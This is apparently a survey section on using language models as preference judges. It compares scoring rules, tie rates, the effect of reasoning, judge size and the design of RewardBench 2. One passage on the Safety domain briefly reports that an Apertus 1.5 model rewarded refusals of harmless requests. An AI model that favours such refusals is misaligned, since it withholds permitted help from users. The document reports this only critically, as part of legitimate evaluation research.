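Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison, in which ties always counted as half correct. They tested GPT-4o and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judges rated responses from 1 to 9 in separate prompts, rated both responses in one prompt, or named the better one. The judges did each task both with and without writing a short explanation first.

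The test items were 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts. For MT-Bench, the team used only pairs on which the annotators were unanimous. The mean of the judge's distribution was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, formats, reasoning conditions and five test categories.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judges rated each response in a separate prompt, as most preference-labelling pipelines do.

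| Judge | Most probable rating, no reasoning | Expected score, no reasoning | Most probable rating after reasoning | Expected score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

When the judges scored without reasoning, using the expected score added 4 points for GPT-4o and 7 to 9 points for the smaller judges. The gain was largest on RewardBench's reasoning category, at 7.7 points for GPT-4o and 17.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

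Almost all of the gain from using the expected score comes from ties. GPT-4o's most probable rating was the same for both responses in 17% of the pairs, and in those pairs the expected score was higher for the better response 72% of the time. Since a tie earns half credit, breaking ties this way adds 3.7 points, close to the observed 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, 35% of pairs tied and the expected score was right on 69% of them, which accounts for 6.7 of the observed 7.1 points. On pairs that did not tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

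The labels recovered from ties are less reliable than the others. GPT-4o was right on about 91% of the pairs that its ratings separated and 72% of the ties. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were about 84% and 69%. A developer who uses the expected score can keep the tied pairs instead of discarding them, but should expect nearly a third of their labels to be wrong.

When both responses appeared in the same prompt, the judge could rate them relative to each other, and the extraction rule mattered less. In this setting, without reasoning, using the expected score raised accuracy on RewardBench only from 87.4% to 87.6% for GPT-4o and from 75.2% to 76.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

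#### Rounding and longer scales

Wang and colleagues also rounded the expected score to the nearest integer, which brought back ties. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.2% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 75.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both accuracies were still higher than with the most probable rating, so rounding kept some of the benefit of using the whole distribution.

On a scale from 1 to 99, rounding the score barely affected accuracy. The rounded score reached 86.5% accuracy for GPT-4o and 78.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, within a point of the unrounded score. The longer scale did not improve accuracy when the most probable rating was used. GPT-4o's ratings tied on 20% of pairs, more often than on the shorter scale, and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. Judges tend to give round numbers, so many responses still share the same most probable rating.

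Subtracting a penalty for downside risk from the expected score raised GPT-4o from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama-3.1-8B from 79.3% to 79.9% on the shorter scale. The choice between a discrete and a continuous score had a much larger effect.

#### Preference strength

A soft label also has to show how strongly people prefer one response. For all 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons, the team converted each pair of rating distributions into a preference between 0 and 1 and compared it with the share of human votes. Using the expected score instead of the most probable rating reduced the mean squared error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama-3.1-8B.

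The same difference appeared when GPT-4o ranked several responses at once. The most probable ranking and the average over the model's probabilities were about equally accurate, but the average had a lower squared error. In that format, the probabilities would add little for a developer training on hard labels but could still help one training on soft labels.

### Saturation in twelve judges

Girrbach and colleagues measured score saturation in their 12 judges on 5,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data. On a scale from 1 to 10, the responses that GPT-4 preferred often averaged above 8. Two of the strongest judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 70B, gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8.

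On the 5-point scale, Llama 3 70B had the fewest ties and InternLM2.5 20B the most. Doubling the number of ratings reduced ties for every judge. The next table shows five of these judges, and its agreement scores count ties as half credit.

| Judge | Ties, 1–5 scale | Ties, 1–10 scale | Agreement with GPT-4, 1–5 scale | Agreement with GPT-4, 1–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | 71.4% | 74.8% |
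| Qwen2.5 70B | 51.8% | 44.2% | 61.6% | 61.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 62.2% | 39.7% | 60.5% | 62.6% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 33.8% | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.8% | 22.9% | 53.9% | 54.1% |

Agreement rose by 3.4 points for Llama 3 70B, but none of the other 11 judges gained more than about 2 points, and some lost agreement. InternLM2.5 20B gave tied scores half as often on the longer scale but still did no better than chance. The new distinctions it made were as likely to be wrong as right. A low tie rate is therefore evidence of better labels only if the judge also orders the formerly tied pairs correctly.

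Averaging scores for several aspects is another way to reduce ties. *Active Learning for Sample-Efficient RLHF* (Schneider, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the ActiveUltraFeedback project, in which Llama 3.3 70B gave each response one overall score instead of a score for each aspect. Its scores tied on 36% of pairs, agreed with UltraFeedback's original annotation method on 44% and contradicted it on 20%. The project's later four-aspect judge tied on only 14.7% of pairs using written integer scores, but the project had also changed the judge and the pool of responses.

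### When the expected score fails

Girrbach and colleagues compared written ratings with expected scores on ten sets of response pairs. They broke ties in the written ratings at random, which on average has the same effect as giving half credit. They also asked the judge whether each response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the response's score.

| Judge | Written rating, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" |
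|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

For the first three judges, the expected score raised average accuracy by 4 to 6 points. The gain was 10 to 13 points on pairs from RewardBench 2, but only 1 or 2 points on a set of long answers to open questions (LFQA) and 2 or 3 points on MT-Bench. The reference labels in LFQA and MT-Bench are human preferences between whole answers, which a judge's small differences in confidence may do little to predict.

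This comparison changed the template as well as the extraction rule. For the expected score, the judges had to output only a rating, whereas the written ratings came from a different template. Prometheus-v2 scored 0 because it did not follow the rating-only instruction.

Qwen3 14B did much worse with the expected score, although its other two columns show that it can tell good responses from bad ones. The paper attributes the failure to poorly calibrated output probabilities. A more specific explanation may be that Qwen's tokenizer splits the rating "10" into two tokens, so a program that reads only the first would treat the best responses as the worst. This would also explain why Qwen3 14B's expected scores had a correlation of −0.15 with a reference ranking of responses, compared with 0.40 for its written ratings. Melikidze and colleagues did not have this problem with a judge from the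 same family, and their scale stops at 5.

That reference ranking came from GPT-5-Mini, which ordered responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts. Among the judges whose expected scores worked, the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42 for Phi-4, from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene-1. Ranking these responses resembles best-of-N selection and picking the best and worst responses from a large pool, where a saturated judge gives many candidates the same top rating.

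The expected score had no such advantage when the researchers compared each rating with a reference rating of the same response. Average correlations over seven tests were 0.59 with both methods for Phi-4, 0.60 against 0.61 for Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.64 against 0.63 for Selene-1. The reference ratings were mostly whole numbers from 1 to 5, so the tests could not measure the benefit of finer distinctions. A developer who only wants to filter out responses rated below 3, for example, has little reason to think the expected score would help.

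### Whether the judge should reason first

In tests by Wang and colleagues, reasoning before rating usually lowered accuracy. When ratings were scored by their expected value, judges without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. When judges rated responses separately on RewardBench, leaving out the reasoning added an average of 6.5 points with the expected score but only 1.4 points with the most probable rating.

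The difference between those two gains suggests that a judge's written explanation settles on one view of the response, and the rating then mostly repeats that view. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 after reasoning, and that of Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.101 to 0.060. This narrowing is a milder form of the collapse that Melikidze and colleagues observed, and of the near-certain labels that reasoning produced in *Constitutional AI*.

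*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found the opposite, that thinking judges are more accurate and less biased. The two findings could both be correct, because reasoning helped in some of Wang and colleagues' experiments and hurt in others.

| Judge and format | Extraction rule | Benchmark | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate ratings | Most probable rating | RewardBench | 85.1% | 84.0% |
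| GPT-4o, separate ratings | Expected score | RewardBench | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, choice between two | Averaged probabilities | RewardBench | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o, choice between two | Averaged probabilities | MT-Bench | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate ratings | Expected score | RewardBench | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choice between two | Averaged probabilities | RewardBench | 74.2% | 68.6% |

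#### Extraction rule

When GPT-4o rated responses separately, reasoning slightly improved results based on the most probable rating and slightly worsened those based on the expected score. Reasoning can improve the judge's final answer while removing information from its probabilities. A developer who uses only the written answer gets the improvement and is unaffected by the lost information. Experiments that compare written answers will therefore tend to favour reasoning more than those that compare expected scores.

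#### Rating format

Llama-3.1-8B did 6.6 points worse with reasoning when it rated responses separately, but 5.6 points better when it chose between two. The other small judges showed the same reversal. Prometheus-2-7B chose the better of two MT-Bench responses 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it, which is worse than guessing.

Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses takes more ability, so a small judge gains more from reasoning through the comparison than it loses in the probabilities. Asking for a rating of each response in the same prompt seems to serve a similar purpose. Prometheus-2-7B reached 80.9% on MT-Bench in that format without written reasoning.

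#### Judge and task

On the same RewardBench comparisons, GPT-4o was more accurate without reasoning, while the three small judges were more accurate with it. But on MT-Bench, GPT-4o did better with reasoning. Knowing only the judge or only the task is therefore not enough to predict whether reasoning helps. The two benchmarks differ in both their questions and the source of their labels, so GPT-4o's opposite results don't show which kind of question benefits from reasoning.

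When GPT-4o ranked more than two responses, it was more accurate if it wrote the ranking directly than if it first compared every pair. Direct ranking was 86.8% accurate on MT-Bench, against 83.7% with pairwise comparison. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and to style, the figures were 69.9% and 62.4%. However, the direct rankings showed more position bias.

#### Length and kind of reasoning

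Wang and colleagues asked for "a short explanation" and tried only one such prompt for each format. Their judges were instruction-following models that had not been trained to reason at length before answering. Newer judges can check a calculation or reconsider a first impression, so results from short explanations may not carry over to them.

The comparison with Qwen3-235B-A22B comes closer, because that model has a built-in reasoning mode and the 15-fold slowdown implies long replies. Its written ratings were still no better after reasoning. But that result depends on the unexplained preferred responses and on ratings of general quality, which may require less reasoning than a mathematics problem.

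The findings on bias conflict more directly. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning made severe position bias more common in pairwise choices. This may be because an explanation turns a slight preference for the first response into a firm one, which is harder to correct by averaging over both orders.

#### Cost

Averaging the ratings from several lines of reasoning could restore some of the lost variation, but at the speeds that Melikidze and colleagues measured, five such runs would take about 75 times as long as computing one expected score without reasoning. Scoring their 30 responses per prompt this way would take about 45,000 GPU hours instead of 600.

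## Tests of larger and smaller judges against fixed labels

Researchers measure the effect of judge size by giving judges of different sizes the same responses and comparing their choices with reference labels. Larger judges usually agree with the labels more often. The advantage is large among small prompted judges, hard to detect on RewardBench 2 above about 30 billion parameters, and small among models trained for judging.

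Studies that compare larger and smaller judges rarely change only the judge's size. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) notes that earlier studies often give a single ranking of judges, which leaves it unclear whether a gain comes from ability, the choice of test questions, less bias or the prompting method.

### Three sizes of PaLM 2

In an early test from 2023, Lee and colleagues measured how often three sizes of PaLM 2 agreed with human annotators about which of two Reddit summaries was better.

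| Judge | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% |

The test used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so the sampling error on each figure is below 1 percentage point and both differences are too large to be due to chance. But Google did not publish the models' parameter counts, so the results can be ordered by model size but not plotted against it.

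Lee and colleagues suggested that position bias explains part of the trend, because the smaller labellers showed more of it. Suppose that averaging the two orders did no better than a coin flip on the 56% of pairs where PaLM 2 Extra-Small chose the same position both times. Its agreement on the remaining pairs would then be:

(0.627 − 0.56 × 0.5) / 0.44 = 0.79

The same calculation gives 0.80 for Small and 0.84 for Large, so position bias would account for nearly all of the gap between Extra-Small and Small. This estimate is probably too high, because averaging can recover some information from contradictory choices, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B in Wang and colleagues' tests. If Extra-Small reached 55% agreement on its contradictory pairs, its agreement on the other pairs would be only 72.5%.

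The prompt also made a large difference. PaLM 2 Large's agreement ranged from 69.8% with eight worked examples in the prompt to 78.0% with detailed instructions and a request for reasoning. PaLM 2 Small's 73.8% is in the middle of that range.

Lee and colleagues compared the 78.0% with the 73–77% rate at which human annotators agree with each other on this dataset. The comparison favors the judge because their test included only pairs on which the annotator had a strong preference, and those are easier than the average pair.

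### Three large judges on RewardBench 2

Melikidze and colleagues tested three prompted judges on all six domains of RewardBench 2.

| Judge | Total parameters | Active parameters | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 0.731 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 0.706 |

The three judges' scores differ by at most 0.038. Switching from the expected score to the most probable rating lowered the 235B judge's score by 0.046 on the same benchmark, so the extraction rule mattered more than the choice among these three models. The ranking of the judges also changed between domains, so a developer who labels mostly mathematics shouldn't choose a judge by its mean score.

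The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. Llama 3.3, the middle model by total parameters, scored lowest, and scores fell as active parameters increased. Llama 3.3 comes from a different company and an earlier generation than the Qwen3 models, so its training could explain its lower score. The team tested no prompted judge below 32 billion parameters, the range where PaLM 2's results suggest that size might matter most.

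### How much of the difference could be chance

The six equally weighted subsets of RewardBench 2 differ in size. Focus has 495 questions, Factuality 475, Safety 450, Math 183, Precise IF (precise instruction following) 160 and Ties 102. If pₖ is a judge's score on subset k and nₖ is the number of questions, the standard error of the mean is approximately:

(1/6) · √[sum over the six subsets of pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ]

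For judges at this level, it is about 0.011. The three small subsets account for around 85% of the variance, so adding questions to Focus or Safety would hardly reduce it.

If the scores of two judges are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 × 0.011, or about 0.016. The 0.013 gap between the two Qwen judges is then 0.8 standard errors, well within noise. The 0.038 gap between the largest Qwen judge and Llama is about 2.4 standard errors, which would be unusual by chance.

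The formula treats every answer as either right or wrong, which is inaccurate for Ties. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) excludes Ties because the subset's official score is a weighted composite with no accuracy for individual questions. If the true error on Ties were twice what the formula implies, the gap to Llama would shrink to about 1.7 standard errors.

A paired test would be better because all three judges answered the same questions. Judges tend to fail on the same hard questions, and a paired test removes this shared difficulty. If the correlation between two judges' results were 0.5, the standard error of their difference would fall from 0.016 to 0.011. The gap to Llama would then be about 3.5 standard errors, and the gap between the Qwen judges about 1.2. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 for the Qwen gap to reach 2 standard errors. The test needs each judge's result on every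 question, not just the subset scores.

### Newer models and active parameters

The *Apertus 1.5* team made a similar comparison because Qwen3-235B-A22B took up four nodes of their computing cluster, and they wanted a judge that would fit on one. They used a later release of the 235B model and had all the judges rate only helpfulness.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|
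| Factuality | 77.9 | 68.0 | 80.4 |
| Focus | 81.4 | 77.0 | 87.5 |
| Math | 75.4 | 71.0 | 74.9 |
| Precise IF | 45.6 | 41.2 | 43.1 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 91.6 | 94.7 |
| Ties | 87.1 | 44.0 | 76.0 |
| RewardBench 2 mean | 76.5 | 65.5 | 76.1 |
| JudgeBench mean | 84.0 | 79.1 | 77.5 |

Qwen3.6-27B matched the 235B model on RewardBench 2 with about a ninth of the total parameters because it scored higher on the Ties subset. On the other five subsets, the larger model averaged 76.1 and the smaller one 74.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

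Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has only 3 billion active parameters, trailed the 235B model by 10.6 points, about six standard errors. The Ties subset accounts for only half of this deficit, although *Apertus 1.5* attributes the deficit to a collapse there. Most of the rest comes from Factuality and Focus.

The ranking is different on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The model with 3 billion active parameters slightly outscored the 235B model there, perhaps because newer models are better at such questions.

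A mixture-of-experts judge therefore has no single size that predicts its score. Total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and active parameters determine how much computation it does per token. Ranking the judges by active parameters gives the same order as ranking them by RewardBench 2 score in this comparison, but not in the one by Melikidze and colleagues. Neither count gives the same order as the JudgeBench scores, where the best judge has the fewest total parameters and the worst has the most.

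### Sizes within one family

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, compared models of the same family and generation. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges choose the better response. Some of the reference labels are human or AI preferences, and others come from benchmarks. The team trained four of the judges on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

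| Judge | Prompted | Reweighted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

Among the prompted Qwen judges, agreement with the labels rose by about 2.5 points for each doubling in size, both from 4 to 9 billion parameters and from 9 to 27 billion. Agreement also depended on the model family. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and did about as well as the 9B Qwen model.

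Cao and colleagues asked each judge which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They then used the reference labels to learn a weight for each attribute, without changing the judge itself. This reweighting narrowed the gap between the 4B and 27B models from 7.0 to 4.8 points. Some of the larger model's advantage therefore came from weighting the attributes in a way that better matched the labels, not from reading the responses better.

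When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons for which both gave consistent answers. The rate was lower for final-answer correctness (66.0%) and factual accuracy (64.2%), the attributes that seem to require the most knowledge.

Fine-tuning on all the training labels narrowed the size gap further, to 2.7 points, and the fine-tuned 4B model beat the prompted 27B model. With just 256 labels from each dataset, fine-tuning raised the 4B model's score by only 1.9 points, slightly lowered the 9B model's and barely changed the 27B model's.

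A larger judge isn't necessarily more stable when the wording of its prompt changes. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on four judgment tasks. Stability did not improve steadily with size on any of them, and the 14B model was the most stable on relevance. However, the smaller judges often gave different answers to the same prompt. The test could not measure the effect of wording on two tasks for the 8B model and one for the 14B model.

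### Why trained annotators gain less from size

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained small models to label preferences for larger ones. They replaced the last layer of each model with one that outputs a single number, then trained the whole model on human preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so these annotators are reward models rather than prompted judges. The table gives their agreement with human labels for four sizes of Qwen2.5.

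| Annotator size | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 63.5% | 63.2% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| 1.5B | 65.9% | 64.7% | 61.0% | 63.9% |
| 3B | 66.6% | 65.3% | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| 7B | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.9% | 65.7% |

A 14-fold increase in size added only 3.2 points. Afzali and colleagues think the gain was small because choosing the better of two responses is a fairly simple decision. That can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2's agreement rose by 15 points on the same kind of decision.

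Training probably explains much of the difference. A prompted judge has to understand the instructions, infer what the annotators valued, compare two texts and express its choice in the right format, and small models can fail at any of these steps. The trained annotators learned what to value from thousands of examples. They also scored each response separately, so they could not favour one because of its position.

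Too little training data may also have limited the models of all four sizes. In a separate experiment with OPT-125M, an older model, average agreement rose from 60.4% to 64.8% when training used 30% of the dataset instead of 10%. Tripling the data helped more than multiplying the model's size by 14. Agreement then levelled off, at 65.6% with 40% of the data and 64.9% with 50%.

The training objective had an even larger effect. Across two small models, agreement averaged 64.8% with the Bradley–Terry loss and 53.8% with DPO, where preferences were inferred from the probabilities of the responses.

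The curve is also noisy. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once, and another table in their paper gives the 0.5B model 65.3% on harmlessness instead of 63.5%. That 1.8-point difference is half the total gain from 0.5B to 7B on that task. The results support a small effect of size, but not a precise estimate of it.

Lee and colleagues trained reward models from PaLM 2 Extra-Small on the full human preference datasets, and their results show how much a small model can gain from training on more human labels.

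| Task | Extra-Small, trained on human labels | Large, best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 78.0% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 69.1% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 72.1% |

The small trained model matched or beat the large prompted one on every task, although Extra-Small reached only 62.7% on summaries when prompted. The two columns come from different samples of the data, so small differences mean little. The trained model also had the advantage of learning from the same group of annotators whose choices it had to predict.

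### Small judges trained for judging

Other projects train models that still write out a judgment, and test them on public benchmarks. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used Qwen2.5-72B to write much of the training data, and kept only judgments that reached the known correct verdict. The training also rewarded the models for ending their reasoning with the correct verdict.

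| Judge | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1 | 23.2 | 69.0 | 79.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.0 | 59.8 | 75.0 | 85.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 61.4 | 66.0 | 75.6 | 84.7 | 71.9 |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | 60.5 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 91.0 | 72.1 |
| CompassJudger-2-32B | 62.2 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 73.3 |

Training reduced the 32B model's average lead over the 7B model from 13.6 points to 1.2. Much of the original gap came from JudgeBench, where the untrained 7B model scored 23.2%. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the scoring probably required the right answer in both orders or counted unreadable replies as wrong. On the other three benchmarks, training reduced the gap from 5.9 points to 0.8.

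The trained 7B model's average also slightly exceeds that of Qwen3-235B-A22B, but it leads only on RewardBench and is behind by 0.9 to 2.9 points on the other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues warn that many models overfit to RewardBench, and their own training data included public preference datasets. But JudgerBenchV2 favours the 235B model, because the benchmark's correct answers are the majority verdicts of three models that include it. The results support the claim that the 7B model is competitive with much larger judges, but not that it is better.

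Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained judges called FARE on 2.5 million examples, emphasizing mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. FARE-20B starts from gpt-oss-20B, which has 3.6 billion active parameters. In each round of training, the model judged new examples, and the team trained it on the judgments it got right. Because gpt-oss also comes in a 120B version, the results can be used to compare training a small judge with using a larger one from the same family.

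| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 | 70.3 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 50.5 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 77.8 |
| RM-Bench | 89.9 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
| When2Call | 61.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 |

Training closed about 45% of the gap to the larger model on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, and 84% on ReasoningJudgeBench. On When2Call, which tests judgments about software tool use, the trained model outscored the larger one. The training data for that task included correct tool calls that the team had altered to contain errors, so the model had practised finding them.

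FARE-20B also outscored specialised judges with 70 billion parameters on every benchmark for which Xu and colleagues list both. This is partly due to its base model. The untrained gpt-oss-20B already beat those judges by more than 7 points on RM-Bench. It also beat Qwen3-8B on four of the five benchmarks, with less than half as many active parameters.

Reports from 2026 have similar findings. In *JudgePanel* (2026), a trained judge was more consistent across response orders than 70B models five times its size. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, a Qwen3-8B judge trained on those preferences was more accurate than a majority vote of eight prompted judges. Adding judges does not help much if they all make the same errors in predicting what people prefer.

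These tests may overestimate how well specialised judges will work in a new labelling project. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, argue that the standard evaluation omits practical issues, including how well a judge scores responses from newer models and answers to questions unlike those in its training data. Both are normal in preference labelling, where the response models change often.

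### The effect of doubling a judge's size

The within-family results can be put on a common scale by dividing each gain by the number of times the model's total size doubled.

| Models | Type | Change in size | Change in score | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Prompted | 7B to 32B | 57.3 to 70.9 | 6.2 |
| gpt-oss | Prompted | 21B to 117B | 66.6 to 73.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | Prompted | 4B to 27B | 63.8 to 70.8 | 2.5 |
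| Qwen3.5 | Fine-tuned | 4B to 27B | 72.9 to 75.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | Reward models | 0.5B to 7B | 62.5 to 65.7 | 0.8 |
| CompassJudger-2 | Fine-tuned | 7B to 32B | 72.1 to 73.3 | 0.6 |

The gpt-oss scores are averages over the five benchmarks in the previous table. The tests differ between studies, so the most reliable comparisons are between prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same models. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of size from 2.5 to 1.0 points per doubling for Qwen3.5, and from 6.2 to 0.6 for the Qwen2.5 models that CompassJudger-2 is built on.

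The effect of judge size also depends on the task. The larger gpt-oss model scored 10.9 points higher than the smaller one on JudgeBench but only 2.1 points higher on RM-Bench, where the smaller one already scored 89.9. A developer who tested only on RM-Bench would conclude that size hardly matters.

Larger prompted judges therefore seem to do better partly because they are better at following the instructions and working out what the labels reward. Training can teach a small model to do both, but it helps less when the judge has to work out the correct answer itself. On JudgeBench, FARE-20B remained 6 points behind gpt-oss-120B and 21 points behind GPT-5.

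## What RewardBench 2 measures in a judge

The comparisons of large judges above rely mostly on RewardBench 2. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed it to test reward models, using 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the model has to score the correct one highest. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% on benchmarks that use pairs.

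About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are requests that people typed to a chatbot, and earlier benchmarks had not used them. Models that did well on the original RewardBench score about 20 points lower on this one.

### The six domains

| Domain | Prompts | Correct response | Incorrect responses | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Answers the user's prompt | Answer a slightly altered prompt | People checked the method, but not every item |
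| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses a request, at least in part | Comply with it | GPT-4o with rubrics, then people |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Reach a wrong answer | Majority vote among sampled answers, then people |
| Precise IF | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the constraint | A program, then people |
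| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | Any of several wrong answers | People |

For the Focus subset, a language model rewrote each prompt to ask for something slightly different, and the incorrect responses answer the rewritten prompts. One original prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. Its incorrect responses are competent answers about the bomb's effect on international relations, its environmental impact and public opinion. A judge that rewards good writing without checking that it answers the original prompt will fail on this subset.

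In Precise IF, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, so they should differ little in general quality. Malik and colleagues did this because it isn't obvious whether a poor answer that obeys a constraint is better than a good one that breaks it. The domain is hard for judges, and Claude Opus 4, for example, scores 41.9%. A program can check many of these constraints, so a developer may not need a judge to label this kind of data.

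In the Safety domain, the refusal is always the correct answer, so a judge that favoured every refusal would score well. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a judge also rewards refusals of harmless requests, the problem that appeared in the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 model.

#### Language models in the factuality labels

Some of the factual errors occurred naturally, and others came from models that Malik and colleagues had instructed to make subtle mistakes. GPT-4o labeled each response accurate or inaccurate, and the team used these labels to build sets of four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set. The team dropped the sets on which the two models disagreed, about 30%, and spot-checked the rest.

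A mistake that both models share can become a wrong label. The filter also tends to remove errors that are hard for language models to detect. Natural errors were harder for reward models than errors that a model was asked to make, so a judge may do worse on ordinary preference data than its Factuality score suggests.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the correct response in every set that passed the filter, but it scores only 73.3% on Factuality when tested as a judge on the benchmark. GPT-4o scores 56.8%, according to published results that *VERA* (2026) reproduces. Part of Claude's drop may be regression to the mean, since the filter also kept its lucky guesses. The prompt probably matters too, because Claude was told to pick the most accurate response in the check but is told to judge overall quality in the benchmark. A developer who cares about factual accuracy should ask the judge about it directly.

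#### The unweighted mean

Because the six domains count equally, one Ties question has almost five times the weight of one Focus question. The average can also hide a serious weakness. In *VERA*, training an 8-billion-parameter judge further on general preference data raised its scores in five domains, but its Safety accuracy fell from 81.4% to 50.4%. That drop alone lowers the average by only about 5 points.

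### The Ties score

Ties questions have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A good judge should rate red and green about equally, and both well above a wrong answer. Suppose a judge rates five answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Correct | Expected score | Most probable rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | 4.9 | 5 |
| Green | Yes | 4.8 | 5 |
| Indigo | Yes | 4.6 | 5 |
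| Pink | No | 4.1 | 5 |
| Brown | No | 2.2 | 2 |

The Ties score combines two tests:

1. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one. With expected scores, the lowest correct answer is indigo at 4.6 and the highest incorrect answer is pink at 4.1, so the judge passes.
2. The gap between the correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. The gap is 4.6 − 4.1 = 0.5 and the spread is 4.9 − 4.6 = 0.3, so the judge passes again.

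With the most probable ratings, indigo and pink tie at 5 and the judge fails both tests. If indigo's expected score were 4.3, the judge would pass the first test but fail the second, because the gap of 0.2 would be smaller than the spread of 0.6. The final Ties score is a weighted combination of the two results, but the paper doesn't give the weights.

Discrete ratings from a confident judge can pass both tests, for example if every correct answer gets a 5 and every incorrect one a 4 or less. But a question can have many answers, and one tie between the lowest-rated correct answer and the highest-rated incorrect one is enough to fail. This helps explain why Melikidze and colleagues found that using the expected score instead of the most probable rating improved results more on Ties than on the benchmark as a whole.

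The second test matters for training because if a judge gives equally good answers very different scores, the policy learns to prefer one of them arbitrarily. Using a judge with a high Ties score prevents this only if training uses the size of the score gap, through soft labels or a minimum difference.

### How judges take the test

The benchmark can use a reward model's scores directly. For prompted judges, Malik and colleagues tried two methods:

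- **Choosing:** the judge sees the prompt and all four responses and names the best one.
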